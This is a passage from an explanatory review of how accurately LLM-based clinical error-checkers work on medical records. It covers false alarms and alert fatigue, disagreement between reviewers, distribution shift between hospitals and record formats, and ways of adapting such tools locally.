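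Whether one right flag in six is good enough depends on how much of a radiologist's time the flags take. At a minute per flag, the three-step version needs 88 minutes to find 14 errors, or about six minutes per error, compared with 16 minutes per error for the one-step version. Half of the errors found across all the test sets put something in the wrong anatomical location, and six minutes seems a reasonable time to spend correcting one of those. Running the model costs $5.57 per 1,000 reports, compared with about $417 for the radiologist. A low positive predictive value therefore doesn't rule out a checker by itself, as long as somebody keeps reading the flags. Kim and colleagues caution that the remaining flags may take longer to judge because they are subtler.

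A bigger gap in the study is that the reviewers read only flagged reports, so nobody knows how many errors the 912 unflagged reports contained or what the sensitivity was. The gain also depended on the model and the type of reports. With the cheaper o4-mini in place of o3, positive predictive value fell back to 8.1%. On 300 chest X-ray reports from a public collection that was already tidy, adding the clean-up step alone raised false flags from 22 to 41.

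### Medication reviews on English records

*A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (Normand, Borsi and colleagues, 2025) tested a harder task than proofreading, which mostly involves checking a report for internal consistency. The model, gpt-oss-120b, had to read a patient's entire coded record and find any problem with their medicines that needed action. OpenAI released this model for others to run on their own computers. The records came from primary care in north-west England, not from hospital wards. The researchers chose 277 patients, including many complex cases, and an experienced clinician judged the model's output for them.

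The model flagged all 206 patients who had a problem, a sensitivity of 100%, and 12 of the 71 who did not, a specificity of 83.1%. Its performance fell when the clinician looked at what the flags contained:

| Among the 206 patients with a problem | Patients |
|---|---|
| The model flagged the patient | 206 |
| It also identified all the problems correctly | 121 |
| It also proposed a fully correct action | 71 |

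The model's output was fully correct for 130 of 277 patients (46.9%), including 59 for whom it correctly made no change. Among the patients who needed a change, only about a third got a fully correct answer.

False alarms were a smaller problem here because medication problems were common. Normand and colleagues estimated that 41.5% of adults in the area had a medication problem that needed action, and that about 90% of the model's flags would be right in that population. But they defined a problem broadly. Eight established rules for specific hazards, such as a beta-blocker for a patient with asthma, matched only about 0.14% of adults at any one time. If a checker looked only for those hazards, about seven of every eight flags would be wrong, even with perfect sensitivity and 99% specificity. A hospital can therefore learn little from a vendor's positive predictive value without knowing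 what was counted as an error.

Of the model's 178 failures, 25 were factual errors, such as mistaking a brand of angina tablet for an opioid. The other 153 came from misapplying medical knowledge to the patient or the setting. For example, one woman took ramipril, a blood pressure drug, as a 2.5 mg and a 1.25 mg tablet because no single tablet contains 3.75 mg. The model called this a duplicate and advised stopping the smaller one. A frail woman of 80 with heart failure had come off four heart medicines nine months earlier, and the model recommended restarting all of them. The prompt had warned that duplicate prescriptions are often deliberate and that preventive drugs may not suit very frail patients, so better instructions alone may not prevent such errors.

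This failure was partly due to the record, which contained only codes. The doctors' free-text notes might have explained why the woman stopped her medicines. A checker that reads the notes could do better, but we can't tell from this study by how much. The clinician judged that about 92% of the failures would cause no harm or mild harm if someone followed the advice without checking it. One could have caused severe harm because the model advised stopping verapamil at once, without checking whether the patient needed it to control their heart rate.

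The perfect sensitivity is probably an overestimate. One clinician made all the judgements after seeing the model's answers, which can bias a reviewer towards agreement. To estimate this effect, Normand and colleagues ran the model ten more times on the same records. It flagged 96.4% of the originally flagged patients again, but left only 62.9% of the unflagged ones unflagged. At that rate, a second run would pass only about 37 of the 59 patients whom the first run correctly passed, and specificity would fall from 83% to just over 50%. However, the clinician might have accepted some of the new flags if the first run had raised them. The researchers estimated that the bias affected accuracy by at least 7.9 percentage points.

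### Prescribing errors in written cases

Ong and colleagues covered 16 medical and surgical specialties, but they used short written cases (vignettes) rather than real records. The 40 fictional patients had 91 prescribing errors in total. The errors were realistic because the team adapted them from a Singapore hospital's reports of mistakes and pharmacists' interventions. A panel of senior pharmacists and physicians set the answer key. Six pharmacists then reviewed some cases alone and others with the output of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

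The pharmacists found 46% of the errors on their own and 61% with the model. This gap could easily be due to chance because there were so few pharmacists (p = 0.38 for the comparison of pharmacists, model and both together). The model alone found 52% of the errors that could cause serious harm, and pharmacists with the model found 66%.

However, pharmacists caught only 43% of dosing errors with the model, compared with 52% when they worked alone. Ong and colleagues point out that dosing varies between regions and institutions, and that the model had learned from general text. Claude's overall accuracy fell from 51% to 49% when it could look up the hospital's own drug guidelines, although the other models improved.

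The model also raised many false alarms. Only 35% of the problems it reported on its own were real, even though the cases averaged more than two errors each, which is more than most real charts would have. When pharmacists worked with the model, 57% of the problems they reported were real, slightly more than the 52% when they worked alone, so they evidently discarded many of its bad suggestions.

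### Alert fatigue

Those pharmacists had about 12 minutes per case. Doctors on a ward have much less time, and they see alerts all day. Alert fatigue means that clinicians respond less readily to an alert the more they see it. According to *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking*, a systematic review, fatigue from one type of alert may spread to others. An error-checker that raises many false alarms could therefore make doctors pay less attention to the allergy warnings they already get.

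Older prescribing alerts give some idea of what to expect. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies in which clinicians overrode 46.2% to 96.2% of alerts. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* counted 4.4 million alerts for 5.1 million prescribed medicines at two Saudi hospitals, where clinicians overrode 95% of the alerts. Inpatient staff there saw 323 alerts for every 100 medication orders.

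Having fewer alerts may not stop physicians from overriding them. In *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, a hospital's software raised fewer than eight interaction alerts per 100 orders, and physicians overrode 92% of them.

High override rates don't prove that doctors are careless, because much of the overriding is a sensible response to irrelevant alerts. In the studies that Poly and colleagues collected, reviewers judged between 29.4% and 100% of overrides appropriate. Doctors most often explained that they would monitor the patient, or that the patient had tolerated the drug before. A change over time would be better evidence of fatigue. The allergy review cites two large academic centres where overrides of allergy alerts rose from 83.3% in 2004 to 87.6% in 2013. The rise was small, though, and the alerts themselves may have become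 less relevant. The danger is that doctors also dismiss alerts that matter. Five of the 23 studies looked at harm to patients, and all five linked inappropriate overrides to more adverse drug events.

An LLM can explain why it raised a flag, which should make the flag easier to judge, but clinicians often don't follow even good advice. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, experts rated 92% of 1,000 outputs behind red alerts as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, yet clinicians followed only 19.5% in full.

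A hospital can estimate in advance how many flags its doctors would see. Suppose a doctor writes 20 notes a day and 5% contain an error. The checker with 38% specificity would flag about 13 notes a day, and one of those flags would be right. The three-step radiology checker, with 92.5% specificity and the same 95% sensitivity, would flag two or three notes a day, and about four in ten flags would be right. Most doctors would probably read two or three flags a day, but hardly any would keep reading 13.

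### When reviewers disagree

Like the Swiss reviewers, those in the English general practice study often disagreed about which records contained an error. Two GPs independently reviewed each consultation, after training and several pilot sessions. The first GP reported a diagnostic error in 136 consultations and the second in 106, but they agreed on only 35. The measured error rate therefore depends on the rule for settling disagreements. It is 1.7% if both reviewers must spot the error independently, 10% if either is enough, and 4.3% after discussion, the figure that Cheraghi-Sohi and colleagues report. Agreement on errors did not improve with practice and was lower in the second half of the reviews than in the first.

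If the first GP were an error-checker and the second GP's judgements were the answer key, the first GP, a doctor with more than 30 years' experience, would have a sensitivity of 33%, a specificity of 95% and a positive predictive value of 26%. Many hospitals would reject software with those results. A checker's low score on real records may therefore be due as much to the answer key as to the checker. The fairest test is to compare the checker with a second clinician who reads the same records.

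Agreement is usually summarised by kappa, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, but this can hide the problem. The two GPs' seemingly good kappa of 0.63 mostly reflects agreement about consultations without an error. In *Adverse event detection by medical record review is reproducible*, different doctors reviewed the same hospital records on two occasions. They agreed fairly well on whether a patient had suffered harm from care (kappa 0.66), but hardly better than chance on whether the harm was preventable (0.03), and preventable harm is what an error-checker is meant to catch. The comparison covered only 19 records, so these figures are rough.

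Hospitals also can't easily get the correct answers for a test from existing codes. Normand and colleagues tried using what happened after earlier medication reviews, but patients' medicines changed within three months at almost the same rate whether the review had recorded a problem (30.8%) or not (30.2%). Their clinician also rejected 22 of the 73 cases flagged by established prescribing rules, though 20 of those patients had some other problem.

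People therefore have to review the records, and their method affects the result. At least two clinicians should judge each record before they see the checker's output, then discuss their disagreements. The hospital should report the checker's results separately for the errors that everyone accepts and for the disputed ones. *Standard Elements in Studies of Adverse Events and Medical Error (SESAME)*, a reporting guideline, asks researchers to describe how they checked their reviewers' work, and a hospital could ask the same of a vendor. Reviewing only flagged records would reveal false alarms but not missed errors, so the reviewers also need to read a random sample of records that the checker did not flag. This sample has to be large because errors are rare.

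## Why accuracy falls at new hospitals and in new data formats

An error-checker's accuracy at one hospital predicts its accuracy at another only to the extent that the two hospitals are alike. Hospitals can differ in their patients, how often their clinicians make mistakes, what they count as correct care, and the format of their records. Any of these differences can lower the checker's accuracy, and the remedy depends on which one caused the drop.

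### What can differ at a new site

For a checker, the input *x* is the text of a note and the correct output *y* is whether it contains an error. Their joint probability splits into two factors in either of two ways:

P(*x*, *y*) = P(*x*) × P(*y* given *x*) = P(*y*) × P(*x* given *y*)

P(*y* given *x*) is the chance that a note with text *x* contains an error. Researchers name each kind of distribution shift after the factor that changes.

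| What differs | Kind of shift | In notation | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | Covariate shift | P(*x*) changes, P(*y* given *x*) does not | More frail people who take many drugs |
| Frequency of errors | Label shift | P(*y*) changes, P(*x* given *y*) does not | Errors in 5% of notes, not 15% |
| Local practice | Concept shift | P(*y* given *x*) changes | A missing blood pressure is an error at one clinic and normal at another |
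| Format | Covariate shift with the same medical facts | P(*x*) changes, the facts and the correct answers do not | The same visit in a new template |

Label shift leaves sensitivity and specificity unchanged, but a smaller share of flags are correct if errors are rarer. Under concept shift, the checker can be wrong even about notes it reads correctly, as Penda's checker was about children's blood pressure.

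A format change is unusual in that every medical fact can stay in place. Write *m* for the facts about a patient, and *f*(*m*) and *g*(*m*) for two ways of recording them. The right answer is the same for both, so a reliable checker would satisfy

checker(*f*(*m*)) = checker(*g*(*m*))

for every patient. Nothing in the way an LLM works guarantees this. Its input is a sequence of tokens, short pieces of text, and a new layout changes the sequence even where a doctor would see the same patient. A doctor who changes hospitals also picks up the new abbreviations within weeks, whereas a model with fixed weights does not.

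Some format changes lose information. A blood urea result of 20 is about normal if the laboratory reports urea nitrogen in milligrams per decilitre, but far above normal if it reports urea in millimoles per litre. If the export drops the unit, even a perfect model can only guess the unit from the rest of the note.

### The layers of a format

**Writing style and abbreviations.** "MS" can mean multiple sclerosis, mitral stenosis or morphine sulphate, and a checker that picks the wrong meaning may flag a correct prescription. *Efficient Standardization of Clinical Notes using Large Language Models* (2025) reports that GPT-4 expanded an average of 16 abbreviations per note when it standardised 1,618 physician notes. *Neurosymbolic Alignment for Physiologically-Safe Clinical Language Models* (2026) describes a test on 500 clinical scenarios altered in three ways: reordered sections with shorthand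 doses, missing items, and ambiguous abbreviations. Of the three, ambiguous abbreviations lowered the safety score most for every method. With all three combined, the best method lost 6.6 percentage points, and one that looked up reference material lost 9.4.

**Templates and copied text.** A template can make two true statements seem to conflict, like the two comparison dates that confused o3 in the radiology reports. Copied text can hide a real error, because a statement that was true when first written may no longer be true. If a doctor pastes in "day 2 of antibiotics" three days running, a checker may miss that the course should have ended. *Efficient Standardization of Clinical Notes using Large Language Models* lists copy-pasted text among the things that LLMs have limited ability to judge.

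Codes can hide the reason for a decision, as when the English medication checker wrongly flagged ramipril tablets as a duplicate. Missing data can do more harm than misleading data. Epic, a large American maker of record systems, supplies hospitals with a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic advises against relying on the model's second version in a patient's first hour if no blood count is available. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) followed this advice at four health systems and had to exclude between 10% and 30% of sepsis cases. The share depended partly on how fast each hospital draws and processes blood, which is unrelated to how ill the patients were.

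**Record standards.** Hospitals exchange records in standard structures, mainly FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), which stores each prescription or result as a small nested file of codes. One patient's full FHIR record can run to over 800,000 lines, according to *Serialisation Strategy Matters* (Pator, 2026). No model could read all of that at once, so somebody has to decide what to leave out. *Large Language Models are Powerful Electronic Health Record Encoders* (2025) points out that JSON, XML, YAML and Markdown, four common ways to write out the same data, use different amounts of text for punctuation and labels, so the same length limit may hold less clinical content in one format than in another. Researchers often use another standard, OMOP (Observational Medical Outcomes Partnership), which arranges records in tables and translates local codes into a shared vocabulary.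 A local drug code with no equivalent becomes a zero, so a checker that reads only the shared codes would miss that drug.

**Scanner and device output.** An image checker's accuracy depends on the equipment that produced the image. *An autonomous agent for auditing and improving the reliability of clinical AI* (Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) tested a skin cancer classifier that had done very well in an international competition. Modest changes to the brightness of the same photographs lowered its sensitivity to melanoma from 0.59 to 0.47, so it missed 53 melanomas in 100 instead of 41.

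### Learning the hospital in place of the disease

A model can also score well at its home hospital through shortcut learning, which means relying on nonmedical marks, such as a scanner's label, that happen to accompany a disease in the training data. Those marks may not indicate the disease elsewhere.

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) is the classic demonstration that accuracy can fall at new hospitals. It used 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) in Maryland, Mount Sinai in New York and a network in Indiana. It measured performance by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the disease than to a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is equivalent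 to guessing, and 1 is perfect.

A model trained on X-rays from both NIH and Mount Sinai scored 0.931 on new X-rays from those two places and 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. The 0.931 is misleading because the same model scored only 0.805 on Mount Sinai patients alone and 0.733 on NIH patients alone. The combined score could exceed both because 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays were labelled as pneumonia, compared with only 1.2% of NIH's. A model that can identify the hospital can therefore rank most pairs of patients correctly without using any information about the lungs. Zech and colleagues tested a program that ignored the image and ranked patients only by hospital, and it scored 0.861.

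A network trained to recognise which hospital an image came from correctly identified 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture to mark left or right, but most regions of the image were enough on their own to identify the hospital. Within Mount Sinai, a network also distinguished images taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department every time. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and one manufacturer's scanners stored images with black and white reversed. Pneumonia was more common on the wards, so even a model built for a single hospital could have learned to use differences between scanners to predict pneumonia.

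Zech and colleagues tested whether models exploit such differences by building training sets with the same size and overall pneumonia rate, varying only how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate in training (Mount Sinai, NIH) | AUROC at those two hospitals | AUROC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5%, 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9%, 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9%, 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

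When the hospital was a stronger predictor of the disease in the training data, the model performed better on data from the hospitals it was trained on and worse on data from elsewhere. This is strong evidence, because nothing else about the training data was meant to differ. The Indiana set had only 39 cases of pneumonia, so the exact figures in the last column are uncertain.

A fine-tuned error-checker could learn shortcuts in a similar way. Suppose most of the training notes with errors came from one ward's incident reports, and that ward has its own template. The model could learn to flag any note in that template. A general LLM that is only prompted has had no chance to learn this shortcut, though it may have learned others from its training text.

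### The Epic sepsis model

Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The best-known warning about the model is an external validation from the University of Michigan, published in JAMA Internal Medicine in 2021, and others followed. Across external validations, AUROC ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

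One suspected cause is that the first version used antibiotic orders as a predictor. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually already suspects an infection, so the model could score well by flagging those patients yet be of little use to a doctor who suspected nothing. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains that the first version also applied the same fixed weights at every hospital, whereas each hospital trains the second version on its own records.

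The study by Wong and colleagues is the newest large test of that second version. It covers 227,091 hospital visits, and every site had fine-tuned the model first. The old version ran silently in the background for comparison and did worse everywhere, with an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.84. The new one still varied a good deal:

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Georgia) | MetroHealth (Ohio) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
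| Visits with sepsis, after exclusions | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity at that score | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

Differences between patients explain some of the fall in accuracy. Wong and colleagues think the model is better at spotting infections patients already have when they arrive than ones that develop during a complicated stay, and Michigan and Oregon supplied data only from large referral centres. Sepsis was also less than a third as common at MetroHealth as in Oregon, so a smaller share of MetroHealth's alerts were correct, even though it had the best AUROC and specificity.

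The third row is the most useful to a hospital considering copying another's settings. The model's scores run from 0 to 100, and Michigan had to set its alert threshold at 14 to catch 60% of cases. With Emory's threshold of 37, Michigan would have caught fewer, although both used the same product.

Local practice affects even the labels used to judge the model. A patient counted as a sepsis case only if they showed signs of organ failure and clinicians had taken a culture and given at least two doses of antibiotics. A hospital whose doctors order more cultures will therefore record more sepsis among identical patients. This is concept shift, and it would change the model's measured accuracy.

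### When the ranking survives and the threshold fails

AUROC does not show problems with thresholds, because it measures only how well a model ranks notes. F1 depends on the threshold for flagging a note and on how common errors are. For example, a checker with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity has an F1 of 0.90 when 500 of 1,000 notes contain an error. When only 50 do, it raises 45 true flags and 95 false ones, and its F1 falls to 0.47, though its AUROC may not change.

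Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, show that a model's F1 can fall much more than its AUROC on a new collection of images. They trained seven kinds of image model on each of four public chest X-ray collections, set each model's thresholds on the collection it was trained on, and then tested every model on all four. They used only X-rays taken from the same direction. When a ResNet50 model trained on PadChest, a Spanish collection, was tested on the NIH's X-rays, its AUROC fell from 0.941 to 0.830 and its F1 from 0.881 to 0.373. It still caught 96% of findings in the NIH images, but its specificity was only 36%, so it flagged most of the images it should have passed.

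The home F1 looks too high. The paper also reports an average specificity of 72% at home, and with findings this rare, that many false alarms should have lowered F1. The true fall in F1 may therefore be smaller than reported. The area under the precision-recall curve, which also emphasises rare findings but does not depend on a threshold, still fell substantially, from 0.811 to 0.561.

No design was consistently robust. Accuracy depended more on which collection a model was trained on and which it was tested on. Rafferty and Rajan also repeated the older experiment in recognising hospitals, and found that a network could still tell the public collections apart almost perfectly. Some of the measured fall in accuracy, though, comes from the labels. Software had extracted most of them from radiologists' reports, using different methods for different collections, and two radiologists who checked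 a sample from the two American hospital collections disagreed with many of the labels. A model can score lower at a new site because the labels there are less accurate or follow different rules.

In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained two models on NIH images and tested them at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi. The new sites had better labels, with three to five radiologists agreeing on each X-ray. The models' ranking of patients held up well. For one model, AUROC fell from 0.857 to 0.824 at Stanford and rose from 0.829 to 0.893 in Hanoi, probably because the labels were cleaner. The thresholds transferred poorly. At Stanford, the same model's sensitivity to fluid in the lungs fell from 42% to under 1%, even though its AUROC for that finding was above 0.82. The model still tended to score affected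 patients higher than others, but hardly any of them scored above the threshold set on NIH data.

An LLM checker usually has no numerical threshold, so its prompt sets the balance between missed errors and false alarms, as it did at Penda. A hospital that reuses another hospital's prompt may get the wrong balance if its own notes are longer, sparser or about sicker patients.

### Whether explanations reveal the errors

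If a model makes more errors at a new hospital, it would help doctors to know which of its outputs to distrust. Many imaging systems offer a saliency map, a heatmap of the parts of the image that influenced the output. The map is meant to help a doctor notice when the model relied on the wrong part of the image.

Chapagai and colleagues tested this on 303,768 decisions for each model. They measured how strongly each heatmap concentrated on the chest and found that this figure did not help to identify wrong decisions once they knew how confident the model was. Adding it to a detector set up at the training hospital raised the AUROC for detecting errors by at most 0.011. For one model, heatmaps focused on the chest went with slightly more errors at the NIH but fewer in Hanoi, so a rule learned at the NIH made the detector worse in Hanoi.

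The model's own confidence was more useful than its heatmaps for filtering out false flags. In Hanoi, 57% of the model's flags were false. Keeping only the half in which it was most confident lowered this to 42%, while keeping only the half with the most chest-focused heatmaps lowered it to 50%.

This weakens the case for heatmaps as a safeguard, but it leaves open whether written explanations from error-checkers would help, because a clinician can look up a result cited in a flag. An LLM's stated confidence may be less informative than an image model's score.

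### The same patient in different layouts

X-ray models and sepsis scores can lose accuracy when they are moved to a new hospital. LLMs might lose less because they were trained on text in thousands of layouts. A few experiments have tested this directly by giving LLMs the same patient data in several formats.

Nguyen, Shiri and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Are Large Language Models for Clinical Numeracy?*, took the vital signs of 200 patients from the Boston database MIMIC-IV, with up to 50 sets of readings each. They wrote them out as structured fields, as sentences in one fixed pattern, and in the varied phrasing of real patient notes. Seventeen LLMs then answered 1,624 questions about them. These are the results for GPT-5:

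| Task | Structured fields | Fixed sentences | Note style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find one value | 100% | 100% | 98.8% |
| Calculate from values | 97.3% | 98.0% | 93.5% |
| Find when a value crossed a limit or peaked | 86.7% | 84.8% | 72.2% |
| Count readings that meet a condition | 78.6% | 79.6% | 62.2% |

Turning fields into tidy sentences made almost no difference to accuracy. Note-style phrasing hardly affected GPT-5's ability to find a single value, but it lowered the model's score by about 15 points on questions that required reading across many entries. A checker needs to read across entries to judge a claim such as "the fever has settled".

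The note-style texts were also about twice as long as the structured ones, and length alone can make counting harder. In an audit of 100 converted samples, 4 were incorrect. If 4% of individual sets of readings were faulty, a patient with ten sets would have about a one-in-three chance of at least one faulty set, and the count could be wrong even if the model counted correctly. So the 16-point fall in counting accuracy probably overstates the effect of format.

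Nguyen and colleagues also ran a comparison that avoids both problems. They kept the fixed sentences and changed one feature at a time. Abbreviating the names of the vital signs and removing the units caused most of the errors, and doing both was worse than doing either alone. Changing the order of the readings or the punctuation between them had a negligible effect. This makes sense if a model uses the name and the unit to identify what a number measures, because "respiratory rate 18 breaths/min" contains more clues than "RR 18". A hospital worried about format should look first at its abbreviations and units, and can probably worry less about order and punctuation.

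The record standard can matter as much as the wording. Pator took the prescriptions of 200 computer-generated patients in FHIR format and asked five models to list the drugs that each patient was currently taking. The data came in four layouts: the raw JSON files, a table, a narrative with one sentence per drug, and a timeline. One medical model, BioMistral-7B, produced no usable answer in any layout, and the smallest of the others did best with the narrative. The F1 scores of the remaining three were:

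| | Raw JSON | Table | Narrative | Timeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.725 | 0.875 | 0.915 | 0.859 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.918 | 0.925 | 0.947 | 0.923 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.996 | 0.987 | 0.985 | 0.874 |

Changing the data layout, which a programmer might do for convenience, shifted Mistral-7B's score by 19 points. The largest model read the raw files almost perfectly and had trouble only with the timeline layout, where it listed the drugs exactly right for 174 patients and got nothing right for 25. A hospital would have to plan for complete failure on some patients, rather than the small errors on every patient that the average score of 0.874 suggests. In every layout, the models that worked were more likely to leave out a drug than to invent one, and a checker that overlooks a drug can't warn about its interactions.

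The narrative and the raw files differed in more than layout. The narrative listed current drugs first, under a heading that identified them, so the model had much less work to do to find them. The raw files of patients with long histories were also too big for some models, so Pator cut them to 100 entries and kept all the current drugs. Even the large model might do less well on real patients' records, which are messier than simulated ones.

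### Results that point the other way

Changing the format of patient cases affected medical students more than LLMs in *The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025). Researchers used an AI to turn 100 written cases into conversations between a doctor and a patient, and then into summaries of those conversations. Four LLMs and a group of medical students decided whether each patient could manage at home, needed a visit or needed tests. The students recommended fewer tests and more self-care when they read the conversations or summaries, while the models' decisions hardly changed. The AI may have dropped or played down some details when it rewrote the cases, so the students may have been right to decide differently. The models also recommended tests for nearly everyone in every format, so any effect of format on their decisions would be hard to detect.

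LLMs can become less accurate when a patient's tone changes. In *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o agreed with the physicians' majority on 91.7% of triage decisions, slightly more often than individual physicians did, but its agreement fell by 10 points when the patient described the same problem in more emotional language. Rewording a case can accidentally change its medical content, so the researchers repeated the analysis on cases where the physicians' majority decision stayed the same. Averaged over changes of tone and gender, GPT-4o still lost 3.6 points and DeepSeek-R1-32B lost 14.2, while MedGemma-27B lost only 1.3. The physicians' agreement changed by 0.8 points on these cases, but comparing the models with them is unfair because the cases were selected for stable physician decisions.

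Most of the models in these studies are small or old, and the strongest ones did best on most tasks, so sensitivity to layout may well shrink further as models improve. But GPT-5's results suggest that it was still sensitive to layout, and a hospital that runs a small model on its own computers can expect a larger effect.

### The paired format test

The best of these experiments use a paired format test, which any developer or hospital can run. The checker reads the same patients' records in two formats. Because the patients, their errors and the correct answers are identical, a change in accuracy beyond the checker's normal variation must come from the format. Comparing two hospitals can't isolate the effect of format, because the patients and errors change too, as they did between MEDEC's exam texts and its Seattle hospital notes.

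In a hypothetical test, a team takes 200 notes that each contain an error and writes each one in both the current template and a new one.

| | Flagged in new template | Not flagged in new template |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged in current template | 140 | 24 |
| Not flagged in current template | 6 | 30 |

Sensitivity is 164 of 200, or 82%, in the current template and 146 of 200, or 73%, in the new one. The 170 notes with the same result in both templates say nothing about the difference. It comes entirely from the other 30:

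Change in sensitivity = (6 − 24) / 200 = −9 percentage points

If format made no difference, those 30 notes would split roughly evenly. A split as uneven as 24 to 6 would occur by chance about once in 700 tests. With 200 different patients in each template, the same nine-point gap would occur by chance about once in 33 tests, so pairing gives much stronger evidence from the same amount of reading.

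The team also needs a set of notes without errors, to see whether the new template raises more false alarms. It should run the checker twice on the same template too, because LLMs can give different answers to identical text, as the English medication checker did. If 15 of the 200 notes change between two identical runs, about half of the 30 changes in the table are random variation, though random variation alone would not make 24 of them go in the same direction.

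Converting records between formats is the weak point of this test. A clinician should check a sample to confirm that each version contains the same facts, because a dropped unit or a helpful new heading would change more than the layout. If the new format itself drops information, as when an export leaves out free text, the result is still useful, but it measures the loss of information, which a better model cannot fully repair.

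A paired test can also estimate how much of an existing fall in accuracy came from format. Suppose a checker has a sensitivity of 82% at its first hospital and 68% at a second. The team rewrites the second hospital's notes in the first hospital's format and runs the checker again, and sensitivity rises to 77%. About nine of the 14 lost points then come from format, which developers may be able to fix by converting the notes or adapting the model. The other five come from differences in the patients, local practice or the reviewers who decided what was an error, so changing the format won't recover them.

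## Adapting a model with public and local data

If a checker does badly on a hospital's own notes, the hospital can change the notes, the threshold for raising a flag, the examples in the prompt or the model's weights. The table lists these methods from least to most intrusive.

| Method | What it changes | Data it needs | What it can break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating the records | The input | Some records in both formats, to check the conversion | Facts with no equivalent in the new format disappear |
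| Moving the threshold | How readily the tool flags | Local notes with known answers | Catching more errors brings more false alarms |
| Adding retrieved examples | The prompt | A store of checked notes, public or local | Unsuitable examples mislead the model |
| Fine-tuning | The model's weights | Many checked notes, public or local | The model can lose abilities it had before |

Rewriting the prompt's instructions raised GPT-5's accuracy on MEDEC's hospital notes by 15 points and is about as intrusive as adding examples. It makes sense to start with the methods at the top of the table, because the later ones generally need more data and fine-tuning is the hardest to inspect.

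### Translating the records

Conversion software rewrites local records into a format the model handles well, for example by expanding abbreviations or adding missing units. The model stays the same, but a poor conversion can do more harm than the unfamiliar format did.

In *Cross-Device Transfer of a Hospital-Trained Fetal Head Circumference Model*, Gao, Hart and Sullivan (2026) trained a small model on about 800 ultrasound images from a Dutch hospital to measure a fetus's head, which helps doctors date a pregnancy. Its average error on other images from that hospital was 2.34 mm. They then tested it on images from a $1,350 handheld probe at a clinic in Georgia, USA, and compared its measurements with those the same sonographer had taken on hospital equipment that day.

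The handheld images were tall, but the model expected wide ones. Forcing each image into the expected shape shrank the head to less than half its size in one direction, and the average error was 49.45 mm. Scaling the image evenly and filling the empty space cut the error to 16.59 mm, and zooming in on the head cut it to 16.12 mm. The original resizing method, a software detail that few papers report, had tripled the apparent error. A text checker might have a similar problem if an export drops units or cuts long records short.

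Conversion can also lose content. Guo, Fries and colleagues (2024), in *A multi-center study on the adaptability of a shared foundation model*, tested a public model of coded health records, built on 2.57 million Stanford patients, at a children's hospital in Toronto and at Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston. The model didn't recognise many of the local codes, so it processed 51% fewer coded events in Toronto, and 31% fewer in Boston, than models built on each hospital's own records. It still predicted outcomes such as death and readmission well, so much of the missing information was probably redundant for that purpose. An error-checker must not lose drug codes this way, so a hospital should count what the conversion drops before attributing poor results to the model.

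### Moving the threshold

A hospital can adjust the threshold of a model that scores patients by running the model on past patients for whom the correct answer is known, then picking the highest threshold that still catches, say, 85% of cases. This doesn't require access to the model's weights.

Yang, Soltan and Clifton (2022), in *Machine learning generalizability across healthcare settings*, compared this method with the alternatives at four NHS hospital groups in England. They trained models to recognise COVID-19 in emergency patients from blood tests and vital signs, then moved each group's model to the other three. At each new site, they tested the model unchanged, with a local threshold, and after fine-tuning on local patients' data. They aimed for a sensitivity of 85% throughout. The table gives averages for the imported models.

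| Hospital group | Sensitivity, unchanged | Sensitivity, local threshold | Sensitivity, fine-tuned | AUROC, unchanged or local threshold | AUROC, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford | 75.7% | 80.4% | 81.4% | 0.866 | 0.873 |
| Portsmouth | 67.2% | 79.2% | 80.1% | 0.869 | 0.889 |
| Birmingham | 71.0% | 88.3% | 86.1% | 0.860 | 0.870 |
| Bedfordshire | 86.2% | 86.2% | 86.2% | 0.915 | 0.925 |

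Setting a local threshold raised sensitivity nearly as much as fine-tuning did, and slightly more in Birmingham. A new threshold doesn't change how the model ranks patients, so it can't improve AUROC, and any extra cases the model catches come with extra false alarms. Fine-tuning improved AUROC at every site, but by no more than 0.020. The Bedfordshire results are weak evidence because only 29 of the test patients there had COVID-19.

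Setting a threshold precisely takes many known cases. Bedfordshire had 30 for this, and with so few, chance can move a measured sensitivity of 85% by about 13 points in either direction. With 200 cases, the margin is about five points. If 5% of a hospital's notes contain an error, finding 200 cases requires reviewing about 4,000 notes. Planting errors takes less work, but the resulting threshold may not suit real errors.

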